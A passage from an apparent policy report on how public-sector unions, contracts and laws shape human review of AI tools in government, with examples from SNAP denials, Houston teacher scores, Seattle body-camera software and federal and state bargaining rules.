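| Staff hours per week | 0 | 33 | 167 |
| Wrong denials caught | 0 | 10 | 30 |
| Wrong denials sent to families | 50 | 40 | 20 |
| Staff hours per wrong denial caught | – | 3.3 | 5.6 |

The quick review takes less than one full-time employee, and the careful one takes slightly more than four. The quick review catches more errors per hour of work, but it also lets through 20 more wrong denials a week, or about 1,000 a year. Preventing each of those takes almost seven extra hours of staff time. If an hour costs the agency $40, that is about $267 per family, which may well be less than the family would lose while appealing.

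The result depends heavily on the detection rate. If caseworkers with ten minutes caught only 30% of the errors, perhaps because they couldn't see the original documents, the extra 133 hours would save just five more families a week, or about 27 hours per family. A union that wins more time for its members but no access to the evidence could end up with a review that takes many hours and achieves little.

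Reviewers also make mistakes. If they wrongly reverse 2% of the 950 correct denials, 19 ineligible households will receive benefits each week. With the two-minute review, the office would make 59 wrong decisions, more than the 50 it would make without review. Most people would consider a wrongful denial worse than a wrongful approval, so the review might still be worthwhile. But a state that faces federal penalties for its payment error rate would focus first on the wrongful approvals.

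In the 33 hours the quick review takes, the agency could instead have caseworkers spend ten minutes on each of the 200 riskiest files. If those files contained 30 of the 50 errors, caseworkers would catch 18 instead of 10. But the other 800 denials would go out unread, which a clause like Ruth's would forbid because it requires a caseworker to review every denial. The plan would also fail if the tool made its worst mistakes in cases that looked routine. A union that agreed to the plan could ask for caseworkers to check a random sample of the 800 as well, to find out whether this was happening.

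## When do union interests and public oversight conflict?

Carefully reviewing every denial in Ruth's office would require more caseworkers than checking only the riskiest files. Her union therefore has a reason to prefer reviewing every denial, even if the extra caseworkers could help more families by answering the phones. A clause can serve both caseworkers and applicants, but a union's support for it doesn't prove that it serves applicants.

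### The case that these clauses protect jobs

A labor agreement that requires human review commits part of an agency's limited budget to that review, even if it catches few errors. Review can also do harm, since caseworkers sometimes reject correct AI recommendations. A family that waits six extra weeks for a caseworker's signature goes without food aid in the meantime, and had no say in the contract that caused the delay.

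Budget shortfalls strengthen this argument. In *Union Members and Bots, Holding Hands*, Goldsmith (2026) notes that New York City projects gaps of more than $23 billion from fiscal year 2028 to 2030. Goldsmith, a former deputy mayor of the city, argues that AI lets its leaders "deliver better services at lower cost" instead of raising taxes or cutting services. If he is right, unnecessary reviews would use money the city could spend on something residents need.

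Seattle's police union, the Seattle Police Officers Guild, bargained to keep review jobs that civilians could do. According to The Stranger's *Proposed Contract Kills Any Hope for Real Police Alternatives in Seattle* (2024), officers earned an average of $68 an hour to review photos and sign off on traffic citations. The guild agreed to let civilians help, but the proposed contract reserved five of the positions for officers, even though the department had assigned only three officers to the task that March. Drivers may benefit when a person checks a photo before the city sends a ticket, but reserving positions for officers doesn't make the check more careful.

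The guild also treated welfare and crisis calls as its members' work. *Lawmakers OK New Contract for Seattle Police Officers, Managers* reports that a temporary agreement required the city's unarmed crisis responders to go out with police officers. The next contract let them respond alone. Until then, the guild's claim to these calls limited a service that city leaders had made a priority after the 2020 police protests.

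### Is an AI system a subcontractor?

A union in Michigan has made a similar claim about AI. On May 13, 2026, the Michigan Civil Service Commission, an independent four-member body, formed a task force to review how the state contracts out work. The resolution creating it didn't mention AI. But Joseph Bellgowan, a labor relations specialist with SEIU Local 517M, argued that when an AI system does work that a civil servant would otherwise do, "that is subcontracting". He asked the task force to evaluate how state departments use AI.

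Classifying AI as a contractor could change who decides whether an agency may automate a job. An older Mackinac Center article describes a Michigan Court of Appeals ruling that the state needs the commission's approval to hire private contractors for services. If AI counted as a contractor, an agency might need the same approval to automate Ruth's work.

The Mackinac Center, a Michigan think tank that promotes free markets and limited government, objects to this idea. In its *Should government unions have the power to block AI?* (2026), Michael Reitz describes the dispute as being over whether governments need "union permission" to use AI. He compares AI to the shipping container, which unions resisted because it threatened dockworkers' jobs. Containers cut the time to unload a ship from weeks to hours and made shipping much cheaper. Reitz concludes that if technology provides better services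 at lower cost, "union demands should not stand in the way". He also mentions Washington State's bill on AI bargaining, to which public employers have raised their own objections.

A union could object to a contract and perhaps delay the project, but the commission would decide whether to approve it, so "permission" overstates what the union would gain from the label. Each union appoints one member of the task force, and the Office of the State Employer, which bargains for the governor, picks five. The state personnel director chairs the task force, which is meant to assess the benefits and drawbacks of contracting and recommend changes to the rules. As of early December 2026, neither the commission nor the press appears to have reported a decision on AI.

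The breadth of Bellgowan's definition gives Reitz a better argument. Taken literally, the definition could cover a program that translates a letter for Ruth if a state interpreter would otherwise have translated it. A model clause published with AFGE's *Model Request for Information Template for AI from Field Services* is about as broad. It would require a federal agency, before contracting for any service that includes AI, to determine in writing that the service did not include "any amount of work" that union-represented employees did or had been the last to do. A tool that read pay stubs would fail that test even if it made no mistakes.

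The definition is also too narrow, because it could miss a tool that does something no employee did before. If Michigan staff never ran the checks that MiCARA now runs on SNAP cases, the state could argue that the tool isn't replacing anyone's work. But a false warning from the tool could cause a family to lose its benefits. A rule meant to protect the public would apply to tools that affect people's benefits or rights, whether or not employees did the work before.

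A contracting review does not necessarily focus on accuracy. *Michigan State Employees Association v Civil Service Commission* (Michigan Court of Appeals, 1985) concerned a policy that let the state contract out personal services on economic grounds. If the commission reviewed AI tools mainly for cost, it could approve a cheap one that wrongly denied many claims.

The Mackinac Center's own plans for AI also need scrutiny. Its *Michigan can use artificial intelligence to improve lives* (2026) recommends using AI to review state regulations, fight fraud and increase transparency. Michigan has already tried automated fraud detection with MiDAS, and the resulting harm had little to do with protecting state jobs.

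### What can defenders of the clauses reply?

Customers dissatisfied with container shipping could choose another carrier, but SNAP applicants can't go to another agency, so somebody has to check whether AI has improved the service. The agency that bought the tool and the company that sold it both have an interest in finding that it has. Caseworkers may have an interest in finding that it hasn't, but they also see the case files, which give them direct evidence about the service.

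In SEIU Local 1000's *Statement on New AI Executive Order* (2026), the California union's president, Anica Walls, says that state workers are already raising concerns about AI tools that create more work and produce inaccuracies. She was responding to Governor Gavin Newsom's order, which prepares support for employees who lose their jobs to AI. Her statement gives the union's view, but an agency could test it by comparing the tool's output with the original files. The agency might not know where to look without staff reports.

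A San Francisco dispute shows how public and union concerns can appear in the same complaint. The dispute is over permit software from OpenGov, which the city's documents don't describe as AI. A representative of IFPTE Local 21 sent the city's Civil Service Commission a letter from members who work on building permits (Wallace, 2026). The members wrote that after more than six months with the product, staff had listed over 50 improvements it needed to match its competitors. They also cited a 2025 report by 16 technical employees, which concluded that the product had such large gaps that it "shouldn't be considered".

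The same letter includes a complaint that the city was replacing skilled staff with expensive consultants, so the members also had jobs to protect. The city wanted new software because its permit system dated from the 1990s, and officials warned that it had to be replaced by December 2026 to avoid a failure that would disrupt permits citywide. But the employees' motives don't determine whether the product lacked the features they listed, and the commission could have asked someone to check.

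The city's contracting rules gave the union a way to object, but in January 2026 commission staff reported that the software was proprietary, which exempted the purchase from the commission's review. In May, Wallace asked the commission to block an expansion of the contract and end the exemption. Many AI products are also proprietary, so the exemption could put them beyond review.

The members left their letter unsigned because they feared retaliation. A union representative can deliver such a warning in her own name, which protects employees who know about a problem but can't afford to lose their jobs. Staff who worked on Robodebt might have benefited from that protection too.

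### Houston's secret teacher scores

Teachers in Houston had a direct interest in challenging an algorithm because it judged their own work. From the 2011–12 school year, the city's school district evaluated them partly with a "value-added" model, which estimates how much a teacher contributed to students' test results. A private company, SAS, compared the average progress of a teacher's students with the state average, divided the difference by its standard error (a measure of uncertainty), and used the result to place the teacher in one of five categories. The district treated teachers with results below –2 as ineffective, so a teacher at –2.01 got a different rating from one at –1.99.

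Teachers could lose their jobs over these ratings. In some years, student performance made up half of a teacher's overall evaluation. In 2012 the district made low value-added results a reason not to renew a teacher's contract, and it set a goal of keeping no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective.

The Houston Federation of Teachers sued in 2014 with a group of individual teachers. Smith (2017), in *Houston Federation of Teachers, Local 2415 v. Houston Independent School District*, the federal court's main opinion, describes how little anyone could check:

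- SAS kept its software secret from the district as well as the teachers.
- The district admitted that it never verified or audited the scores.
- Teachers could not reproduce their own scores, and neither could the union's expert, who had much more access to the code.
- Correcting one teacher's score meant paying to rerun the analysis for the whole district, which could change everyone else's.

Smith, a magistrate judge, relied on an earlier case about two air traffic controllers who were fired over drug tests and couldn't have their samples retested because the samples no longer existed. An appeals court had ruled that this denied them due process, the fair procedure the Constitution requires before a government takes away certain jobs or benefits. Smith thought Houston's teachers had at least as strong a claim, because a urine sample can be retested but an outsider couldn't verify a secret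 score.

In May 2017 the judge refused to let the district win without a trial on the teachers' claim that they could not check how their scores were calculated. He rejected their other constitutional claims, including the argument that the scores were an irrational way to measure teaching. One of the union's own experts had agreed that good evidence linked the scores to a teacher's effect on test results, and the Constitution lets governments use "blunt tools". The court never decided that the scores were wrong.

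The two sides settled that October. The district agreed to pay $237,000 in legal fees and stop using "unverifiable" value-added scores as a basis for termination, according to *Houston District Settles Lawsuit With Teachers’ Union Over Value-Added Scores* (Loewus, 2017). It had already ended its contract with SAS in 2016. The settlement doesn't rule out a score that teachers can test for themselves, but the union's president said no contractor was willing or able to meet that standard.

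No collective agreement produced this result. Texas bars teachers from collective bargaining, and the court's ruling rests on the Fourteenth Amendment. The lawsuit showed that the district made decisions about people's jobs with numbers it couldn't explain, but it didn't make the algorithm public. Smith wrote that when a secret algorithm denies employees a fair process, the remedy is to overturn the policy "while leaving the trade secrets intact".

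The union still mattered because it could pay for three years of litigation and find an expert to examine the code, which few teachers could have done alone. The legal argument may also be more useful to the public than a contract clause would have been, because people don't need to belong to a union to make it. A family that loses its existing benefits because of a secret score also has a constitutional right to a fair procedure, so its lawyer could cite the Houston opinion, though other courts wouldn't have to follow it.

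It is less clear whether Houston's students gained. They were better off if the district stopped pushing out good teachers because of faulty scores, but worse off if weak ones became harder to remove. AFT's *Federal Suit Settlement* adds that the district agreed to set up a panel of district and faculty representatives to discuss teacher evaluations, with no seats for parents or students.

### Police officers and body-camera software

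Seattle's police guild also objected to software that judged its members, but that software offered the public a check on officers who can arrest people and use force. In 2021, the police department began using Truleo, a program that transcribes body-camera audio and alerts supervisors to language such as insults and threats. The Spokesman-Review reports that the department renewed the contract on January 15, 2023, for two more years and $400,000, after a two-year trial showed promise. The department canceled it on February 7.

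Mike Solan, the guild's president at the time, told a radio host that he had been "irate" and that officers felt "spied on". He said the department ended the contract the same day he complained to the police chief. The department instead cited reactions to news coverage of privacy concerns. Axios' *Seattle police union accuses department of "spying" on officers* (2023) suggests the union's objections may have been the bigger factor.

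The timing later drew attention. On January 23, the body camera of the guild's vice president, Daniel Auderer, recorded him laughing on the phone with Solan about the death of Jaahnavi Kandula, a 23-year-old student struck by a police car. According to Open Vallejo's *Seattle police ended body camera analysis* (2023), Truleo's software marks videos as a risk if they contain certain words, including "dead", which Auderer had used. He said he had been mocking lawyers and hadn't known the camera was recording. The timing doesn't prove that the guild opposed the software to hide the call.

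A department employee found the video during routine work. The city's police accountability office opened an investigation only after a department lawyer contacted it on August 2, more than six months after the call. An alert in January might have brought the recording to a supervisor sooner, but the supervisor would still have had to act on it.

There were good reasons to object to the way Seattle used Truleo. Axios' *Seattle police stop using AI system to analyze bodycam footage* (2023) reports that the American Civil Liberties Union of Washington was concerned about how much information body cameras collect on civilians, including people not suspected of a crime. Seattle Red, a local opinion site, reports a separate complaint from police guild members, who thought the department was looking for reasons to discipline them and who learned of the software only after the city had used it for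 about two years.

These objections need different solutions. Truleo says it can automatically remove details that identify civilians, which might address part of the ACLU's concern but would not help an officer worried about discipline. The guild's concern calls for advance notice and a rule on how supervisors may use an alert. Canceling the contract satisfied both groups but also removed a way to find misconduct that nobody had reported.

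That loss could be large, because people watch very little of the footage. In Vallejo, California, officials in most cases review video only after critical incidents, according to a police press release cited in Open Vallejo's *Under union pressure, Vallejo police chief ends body camera analysis* (2023). Vallejo's chief also dropped Truleo under union pressure, after the software allegedly began to reveal unprofessional behavior. Truleo's chief executive, Anthony Tassone, said in 2023 that Seattle and Vallejo were the only agencies to have canceled, and that neither had met with its union to explain the benefits. He was selling the product, but he may be right that earlier talks could have prevented the cancellations.

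An officer whom Truleo flags can defend himself much more easily than a Houston teacher could, because he can play the recording. A contract could let supervisors watch the video after an alert but prohibit discipline based on the alert alone. That would protect officers from the software's mistakes while still allowing discipline for mistakes the video shows they made.

Seattle's police contract, which runs through 2027, gives the guild more influence over such a plan than Ruth's union has over SNAP denials. The city must negotiate with the guild before changing how supervisors review minor misconduct, so the guild could probably demand bargaining before the department added AI alerts to that process. Disciplinary decisions can also go to arbitration. Axios' *Seattle police contract leaves accountability gaps* (2026) notes that an officer fired for misconduct can win reinstatement this way,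 sometimes after years.

### When do the interests match?

Staff and the public both benefit from fixing a tool whose errors harm clients and expose employees to blame. Their interests can differ when the tool performs better than the staff or monitors them.

| What the AI does | What the union is likely to want | What the public needs |
|---|---|---|
| Makes errors that staff must correct or take the blame for | Fewer errors and time to correct them | The same |
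| Decides faster or more accurately than staff | A continued role for staff | Use of the tool, with a person who can fix its mistakes |
| Costs less but makes more errors | A continued role for staff | An honest comparison of the savings and the harm |
| Monitors how staff treat the public | Limits on monitoring and discipline | Detection of misconduct without needless surveillance |

Suppose, hypothetically, that a tool would wrongly deny 3 of every 100 eligible families, while caseworkers alone would wrongly deny 8. A contract that reserved every decision for caseworkers would then lead to five more wrongful denials per 100 eligible families than using the tool alone. Letting the tool make recommendations and having caseworkers check its denials might be better than either, provided the caseworkers corrected more mistakes than they added. This arrangement would also need fewer caseworkers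 than the contract would, so the union might resist it.

An agency could reduce that resistance by dealing with jobs separately, as the postal contract did. If Ruth's agency guaranteed that she could move to interviewing applicants or handling appeals, her union would have less reason to defend a review that caught few errors. The agency would save less money at first, so it may prefer to argue about the review clause.

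Disputes over monitoring are harder to settle with a job guarantee, because it doesn't help an employee who fears discipline. Suppose software found that one of Ruth's coworkers denied applicants with foreign names twice as often as everyone else. The union would have a duty to represent him fairly, and it might challenge the software. The union would be right to insist on seeing the data, since his cases might be harder. But if it kept the agency from looking for such patterns at all, applicants would lose a protection that reviewing files one at a time can't replace.

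### Who speaks for the people receiving benefits?

Nobody at a normal bargaining table represents applicants directly. Managers are supposed to act for the public as a whole, but they may also have bought the tool and promised the legislature savings. Michigan's contracting task force has seats for the unions and the state employer but none for people who use state services. Route Fifty's *Artificial intelligence creates a brave new world for state agencies in Michigan* (2026) describes a bill that would create a separate AI governing board. One of its three members would be an expert in ethics, civil rights or privacy and another would represent the private sector, but neither would need to have ever applied for benefits.

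Seattle gives outsiders more ways to take part. Since September 2017, a city ordinance has required the city council to review and approve new surveillance technology before the city acquires it. The ACLU and the Seattle Privacy Coalition helped with this effort. The Seattle Community Police Commission (2025), a civilian body, also wrote to the council about the guild's contract. It acknowledged that the negotiations had aimed to strengthen supervision, but others had negotiated the terms it was commenting on.

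Some unions bring outside groups' demands into contract talks, which organizers call bargaining for the common good. In 2019, Chicago's teachers went on strike with demands that included affordable housing, and their settlement promised a nurse and a social worker in every school. This approach could work for AI too. Ruth's union could invite a legal aid office to help write its proposals. Legal aid lawyers see families after the denial arrives, so they might ask for terms that caseworkers wouldn't think of, such as a plain explanation of how AI contributed to the decision.

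The union would then have to decide what to give up for those terms. The Pennsylvania agreement's advisers, Miller and Conti-Cook, presented it as a win for workers and the public, but only the union and the state signed it. In San José, IFPTE Local 21 gave up its proposed committee seats for community members while still demanding protection from layoffs.

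## Can governments widen or cancel these bargaining rights?

A union can decide what to give up for a review clause only while the law lets it bargain, and elected officials can change the law. In 2021, President Biden told federal agencies to negotiate over technology, but President Trump later removed many of those agencies from collective bargaining. In 2026, Washington State's legislature and California's governor each stopped a bill that would have given public unions an earlier say over AI.

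### Biden's order to bargain over technology

The federal labor statute lets an agency choose whether to bargain over technology. President Biden made that choice for agencies on January 22, 2021, when he issued Executive Order 14003, which required agency heads to negotiate over every subject on the statute's permissive list. OPM, the federal government's personnel office, told agencies in guidance to bargain over these subjects in good faith and to use mediators or the Federal Service Impasses Panel if talks stalled.

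OPM gave a modest example of a technology proposal: a union might ask an agency to provide a particular type of technology to help employees do their work. But the order would also have helped a federal caseworker in Ruth's position ask for the right to approve denials, since methods of performing work are on the same list as technology. Her agency could still have rejected the clause, but Biden's policy didn't let managers refuse to discuss it just because the subject was permissive. Managers could still delay, and HUD turned down its call-center union's proposals in April 2022, while the order was in force.

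President Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. In *Guidance on Revocation of Executive Order 14003*, Ezell (2025), then OPM's acting director, told agencies to stop negotiating over the permissive subjects immediately. If a signed contract required managers to negotiate over these subjects, the agency was to work with the union, as the law allowed, to suspend, revise or rescind the requirement. At that stage, a contract term still slowed the reversal of a policy that would have ended at once if it had existed only as an instruction to managers.

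Under the new administration, OPM's *Guidance on Revocation of Executive Order 14119* also advised agencies to renegotiate contract terms on joint committees "at the earliest practicable juncture". It gave the same advice for terms on "pre-decisional involvement", which means consulting a union before managers make a decision. Any federal agency that had agreed to a committee like the one in AFGE's model AI clauses would have had to try to remove it through bargaining.

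### Human review in two White House memos

Federal agencies also follow AI rules from the White House budget office, and these changed less than the labor rules did. In March 2024, under Biden, the office issued memo M-24-10. For AI that affected people's rights, agencies had to identify the decisions that needed extra human oversight and, where practicable, let people appeal a harmful decision to a human. They also had to seek feedback from the people affected. The memo listed outreach to federal labor unions as one way to do this, but an agency could consult a union without agreeing to anything.

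The budget office replaced that memo with M-25-21 in April 2025. Agencies using "high-impact" AI, which includes many systems that help decide who gets government benefits, must still arrange suitable human oversight and train the people who operate the system. Where appropriate, people affected by a decision should get a timely human review and a chance to appeal. The memo's consultation rule names end users and the public. A federal caseworker might count as an end user, but the rule gives her union no role of its own.

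The promise of human review therefore survived the change of president better than the union's role in the process did. But the promise is weak, because "suitable" oversight is about as vague as the wording in Pennsylvania's side letter, and an agency's chief AI officer can waive the requirements for a particular system. A rejected applicant also normally can't sue an agency for ignoring a budget office memo.

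### The national security orders

Revoking Biden's order only let agencies choose again whether to bargain over technology. Two months later, Trump used a much stronger power in the labor statute itself. A president may exclude an agency from the statute after determining that security, intelligence or investigative work is a primary function of the agency and that applying the statute there would be inconsistent with national security. According to the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit in *American Federation of Government Employees v. Trump* (2026), every president since 1978 except Biden has used this power. The court thought Trump's order was probably the largest single exclusion so far.

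Executive Order 14251, which Trump signed on March 27, 2025, covered the departments of State, Justice and Veterans Affairs, the Environmental Protection Agency, and nearly all of the Defense, Energy and Treasury departments. It also covered agencies with a less obvious link to security. The Congressional Research Service's *National Security Exclusions from the Federal Service Labor-Management Relations Statutes* (2026) gives the Food and Drug Administration and the Bureau of Land Management as examples, and notes that the order doesn't describe how the excluded agencies do security work. A second order on August 28 added more agencies, including the National Weather Service. The Economic Policy Institute's *Executive Order on “Exclusions from Federal Labor-Management Relations Programs”* (2025) says more than a million employees would lose bargaining rights under the first order.

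The administration argued that union contracts kept agencies with security missions from dealing with poor performance and misconduct. OPM also pointed to contract terms that limited layoffs and the return to in-person work. Unions replied that security was a pretext, citing a fact sheet in which the White House accused some unions of having "declared war on President Trump's agenda" and offered partnership to unions that worked with him. The National Treasury Employees Union (NTEU) argued that none of the agencies it represented did security or investigative work as a primary function.

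The White House's *Executive Order No. 14251. Exclusions From Federal Labor-Management Relations Programs* links national security to a Transportation Department workforce that is "adaptive to new technologies and innovation". An official who thought bargaining would delay an AI tool could use the same reasoning at almost any agency.

### What happened to existing contracts?

The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) ended most of its union contracts on August 6, 2025. The Economic Policy Institute reports that this affected about 370,000 employees. The EPA followed two days later, and in September the Bureau of Prisons canceled a contract covering more than 30,000 workers.

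Other agencies waited for the courts until February 12, 2026, when OPM told all agencies under the two orders to go ahead. The Internal Revenue Service ended its national contract two weeks later. By mid-March, the Energy Department and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency had also canceled contracts for some of their workers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Strips Federal Worker Union Rights as Legal Fights Drag On* (2026).

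Even before these later cancellations, the share of federal employees in a bargaining unit had fallen from about 56% early in 2025 to 38% that December, according to Federal News Network's *OPM directs agencies to move forward with ending collective bargaining* (2026). The article also reports that OPM wanted agencies to cancel pending arbitrations and unfair labor practice charges, and allowed them to "disregard" grievances from employees who had lost their bargaining rights.

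That instruction may damage a review clause more than losing the next round of bargaining would. If a union had waited a year for a hearing about denials that no one had read, the agency could cancel the hearing, and no arbitrator would ever decide whether the agency had broken its promise.

Arbitration may also be getting harder to start. According to Law360's *Federal Unions Urge Court To Scrap Arbitration Restrictions*, four federal unions have asked a judge to overturn a federal labor agency's new restrictions on obtaining arbitration panels. For decades the agency honored a union's request without asking for the employer's consent. If it now requires consent, an employer accused of breaking a contract could stall the case by refusing.

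### What have the courts decided?

Unions won several early rulings against the first order, but appeals courts put the broadest ones on hold. In May 2025, an appeals court in Washington, DC paused an injunction that NTEU had won. The court reasoned partly that the union wasn't facing irreparable harm, because OPM had told agencies not to end contracts until the litigation was over. The VA and EPA ended their contracts that August anyway, and OPM withdrew the advice in February 2026 while the case was still pending.

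Two narrower injunctions were still in place in March 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service. One protected staff at the Defense Department's schools for its personnel's children. The government had failed to show that bargaining with those employees during the appeal would harm national security.

In AFGE's case, a judge in California had blocked the order because it might be retaliation for the unions' criticism and lawsuits. The Ninth Circuit threw out that injunction in February 2026 and issued an amended opinion in June. The court assumed the unions could make a basic case of retaliation, but concluded from the evidence so far that Trump would have issued the order anyway. It did not decide whether he had exceeded his power under the statute. One of the three judges, John Owens, added that a ruling on a preliminary injunction may offer little guidance about the final result.

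The unions have also had to argue about where they can bring their claims. The government argued that the claims belonged before the FLRA. The Ninth Circuit disagreed because it saw no sign that Congress meant for unions to challenge their exclusion from a system by using that system. Wagner (2026), in *FLRA ruling puts ball back in courts’ court on Trump’s union EOs*, reported that NTEU believes a recent FLRA decision supports its argument that it has no administrative route. Until the courts settle this, a union may spend years arguing over where its case belongs before anyone considers what happened to its contract.

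### The contract that the VA canceled twice

AFGE's national contract with the VA shows how little a court victory may restore. Barron (2026), in *AFGE Local 2305 v. United States Department of Veterans Affairs*, an opinion by the chief judge of another appeals court, sets out the main events:

- August 8, 2023: The contract took effect for three years.
- August 6, 2025: The VA terminated it.
- March 13, 2026: Judge Melissa DuBose ordered the VA to reinstate it, finding that the termination was probably retaliation.
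- March 20, 2026: The union complained that the VA had reinstated the contract in name but was still refusing to take part in grievances and arbitration.
- March 26, 2026: The VA terminated the contract again.
- March 27, 2026: DuBose gave the second termination no effect and ordered the VA to comply with the contract "in both form and substance".
- May 16, 2026: The appeals court left the reinstatement in place but paused part of the March 27 order.

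As Government Executive (2026) summarized it, the VA's position was that it could reinstate the contract but ignore all its provisions. The VA told the district court that if it broke a term, the union should use the contract's procedures for breaches. But the union had accused the VA of refusing to take part in those procedures. On appeal, the VA also argued that the contract was "inoperable" because the president's order had ended the grievance system that enforced it. The appeals court gave this argument little weight because the VA had raised it too late, and observed that the VA had kept the contract in place for months after the order without saying it was unworkable.

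By then the contract was running out. In August 2026, a judge ordered the VA to keep its AFGE agreements in force. In October, *Appeals court seemingly OKs VA’s contested union contract expiration* (Wagner, 2026) reported that a three-judge panel had criticized that ruling for examining whether the VA was complying with particular contract terms.

The contract was in force for two years of its three-year term, canceled for seven months and formally back for about five. These cases weren't about AI, but a human-in-the-loop clause in the same contract would have been canceled and formally restored with it. In the contract's final year, a union that caught the VA letting software decide claims by itself would have had great difficulty getting anyone to enforce the clause.

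In July 2026, unions sued over how the Defense Department carried out Secretary Pete Hegseth's instruction to end most union contracts. They allege that the process was so slapdash that it took bargaining rights from employees exempt from Trump's orders, according to Wagner (2026), in *Unions sue to restore DOD collective bargaining rights, asserting ‘chaos’*.

### Can Congress reverse the orders?

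The House of Representatives passed the Protect America's Workforce Act on December 11, 2025. The bill would rescind both of Trump's orders and restore bargaining for the employees they cover. The Senate also had to pass it, and by February 2026 unions were still pressing senators to take it up. Unions also tried to use the annual defense bill. In 2025 the House included a provision to halt the first order, but the Senate removed it (Wagner, 2026, *Union renews call for lawmakers to override Trump’s anti-union EO*).

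The November 2026 elections improved the unions' chances of regaining bargaining rights. Democrats will control both chambers of Congress next year, and labor leaders hope the current Congress might act on some of their priorities before then (Wagner, 2026, *Post-midterms, federal unions push for pay raise, restoration of bargaining rights*). The diplomats' union has already asked the incoming Congress to restore bargaining rights (NJTODAY.NEWS, 2026, *Diplomats' union urges new Congress to restore federal bargaining rights*). As of early December, no law had reversed the orders. Trump could veto a bill that did, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

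Even if a bill passed, it would restore only the old rules. Technology would still be a permissive subject, so agencies could decline to discuss an approval clause unless Congress also changed that rule or another president issued an order like Biden's.

### Washington's bill on AI bargaining

Washington State's House Bill 1622 would have written a stronger rule into law by requiring public employers to bargain over the decision to adopt AI if the technology affected wages or performance evaluations. For state employees, it would have made an exception to the 2002 ban on bargaining over technology. Washington State Standard's *Washington lawmakers to consider requiring union talks over government use of AI* (2025) quotes the bill's sponsor, Representative Lisa Parshley, as saying that the biggest technology decisions in 2002 were about which desktop, fax machine or phone to buy.

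April Sims, president of the Washington State Labor Council, argued that agencies already have to bargain over changes to pay, hours and working conditions, but under current law those talks happen after a tool is in place. The bill would have moved them earlier. The HUD dispute supports her argument, since the union won an order to resume talks about a platform, but HUD could keep using it.

The Association of Washington Cities (AWC) led much of the opposition. In *AI bargaining bill fails to advance out of the House* (2026), AWC argues that elected leaders should decide which tools serve their community, and that bargaining would delay tools that save taxpayers money. It says cities have far fewer workers per resident than they did 20 years ago and want AI to support those workers, not replace them. It also warns that so many ordinary programs now include AI that bargaining over each one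 would be slow and expensive.

The last objection was the most practical, and legislators partly answered it with an amendment. It would have let employers accept a vendor's updates to AI they already used without bargaining over them, even if the updates affected pay or evaluations. Cities would not have had to negotiate over every new version of a word processor, but the amendment would also have opened a large gap. If Ruth's agency had bought a tool that only sorted files, it might not have had to bargain over a later update that made the tool recommend denials.

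On the other hand, the bill defined AI to include systems that produce predictions, recommendations or decisions, so unlike Pennsylvania's clause, it would have covered a risk score. But like the federal test, it applied only if a tool affected employees, so it might not have covered one that harmed only applicants.

AWC proposed instead that cities notify and consult affected employees about generative AI outside collective bargaining. A city could do this quickly, and good managers would learn from it. But a city could also buy the tool regardless of what employees said, which is why unions wanted a duty to bargain.

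The bill passed the House in 2025, mostly along party lines, and died in the Senate. A House committee revived it in January 2026, but it missed a mid-February deadline for a vote of the full House.

State employees still have some protection under a September 2025 directive from the Office of Financial Management, part of the governor's administration. Agencies must give unions six months' notice of any generative AI that would cause a "consequential change" in wages, hours or working conditions, and unions can then demand to bargain. The directive also requires human review, but only when agencies use these systems for employment decisions. Ruth would get human review of an AI evaluation of her work, but the directive would not guarantee the same for the families whose files she handles. Parshley called it an "excellent first step" but wanted a law that would bind future administrations.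 Federal employees had already seen a new administration quickly drop its predecessor's policy.

### California's two notice laws, one of them vetoed

California's AB 2656 would have required less than Washington's bill because it called for notice but not bargaining. State and local employers would have had to notify a union in writing at least 45 days before developing, buying or requiring the use of generative AI to do work within the scope of its members' jobs. Both chambers passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 30, 2026, according to CalMatters' *AB 2656* (2026).

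The Peace Officers Research Association of California, a police group, sponsored the bill. In the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2656* (2026), an analysis of an earlier version of the bill, the group argues that agencies often adopt AI without hearing from the employees it affects most, who could identify risks in time. A coalition of counties and other local governments replied that the bill was too broad and would cover harmless programs such as note-takers in video meetings. They added that state labor law already requires them to negotiate when AI significantly affects working conditions.

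Their second point is true, but under that law the employer judges first whether the effects are significant. A notice rule would have let the union judge for itself.

The bill's trigger was also vague, since the version before the committee didn't define "scope of work". Two lawyers who advise public employers wrote in Bloomberg Government's *New California AI Bills Put Labor Union Notice Duties in Focus* (2026) that the trigger would be hard to apply when a tool helps employees work faster without replacing them. They praised an AI system that spots wildfire smoke and alerts dispatchers before anyone calls 911. But that system probably isn't generative AI, so the bill might not have covered it. The bill might also not have covered a risk score on Ruth's screen, which could affect far more families than a meeting note-taker.

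Newsom had objected to AI notices before. In 2025 he vetoed SB 7, a bill on automated firing and discipline, and criticized its "unfocused notification requirements" for businesses using "even the most innocuous tools", as the National Law Review reported. AB 2656 was more focused because it applied only to public employers and sent the notice to a union instead of to each worker, but local governments still thought it was too broad.

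California has a related law, AB 339, which took effect on January 1, 2026. It requires local agencies to give a union 45 days' notice before they seek bids for a contract that covers work the union's members do. Local governments say the law has been very burdensome because it takes a lot of staff time and legal advice.

AB 339 could help Ruth if she worked for a California county. Her union would probably hear 45 days before the county asked companies to bid on processing food aid applications with AI, and could ask about error rates before the county chose a vendor. But the law concerns contracts for services, so the county might not have to notify the union if it switched on an AI feature in software it already had, or if its own staff built a tool. AB 2656 would have covered both cases, provided the AI was generative and did caseworkers' work.

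Under another California law, a state agency that uses generative AI to communicate with someone about government benefits must disclose this and explain how to reach a human employee. Applicants don't need a union to receive the disclosure. But the law covers state agencies, while counties run food aid, and the employee who answers the phone may have no power to change the decision.

### New York's attempt to require human review by law

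New York tried to put the review duty into a statute. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Legislative Oversight of Automated Decision-making in Government Act, or LOADinG Act, in December 2024. In its original form, the act required meaningful human review when state agencies used automated systems to deliver public benefits. Reviewers had to be trained, understand the system, and have the authority to change its decisions. This is much closer to what Ruth needs than the wording of Pennsylvania's side letter. The act also aimed to keep AI from displacing state employees or weakening their rights under existing contracts.

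A statute is harder to pass than a memo is to write, but legislators can still narrow it quickly. They amended the act early in 2025, within months of its signing. The amendment shifted the act's focus to an inventory of the state's AI systems and disclosure of the tools agencies use in employment decisions. Many descriptions of the law are based on the 2024 text, so an applicant or union hoping to rely on the original review duty would first need to check whether it survived.

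### Is a statute safer than a contract?

| Form of the promise | Who can it protect? | Who can enforce it? | How can officials undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order or agency memo | Employees, the public or both | Mainly the officials in charge | By issuing a new one |
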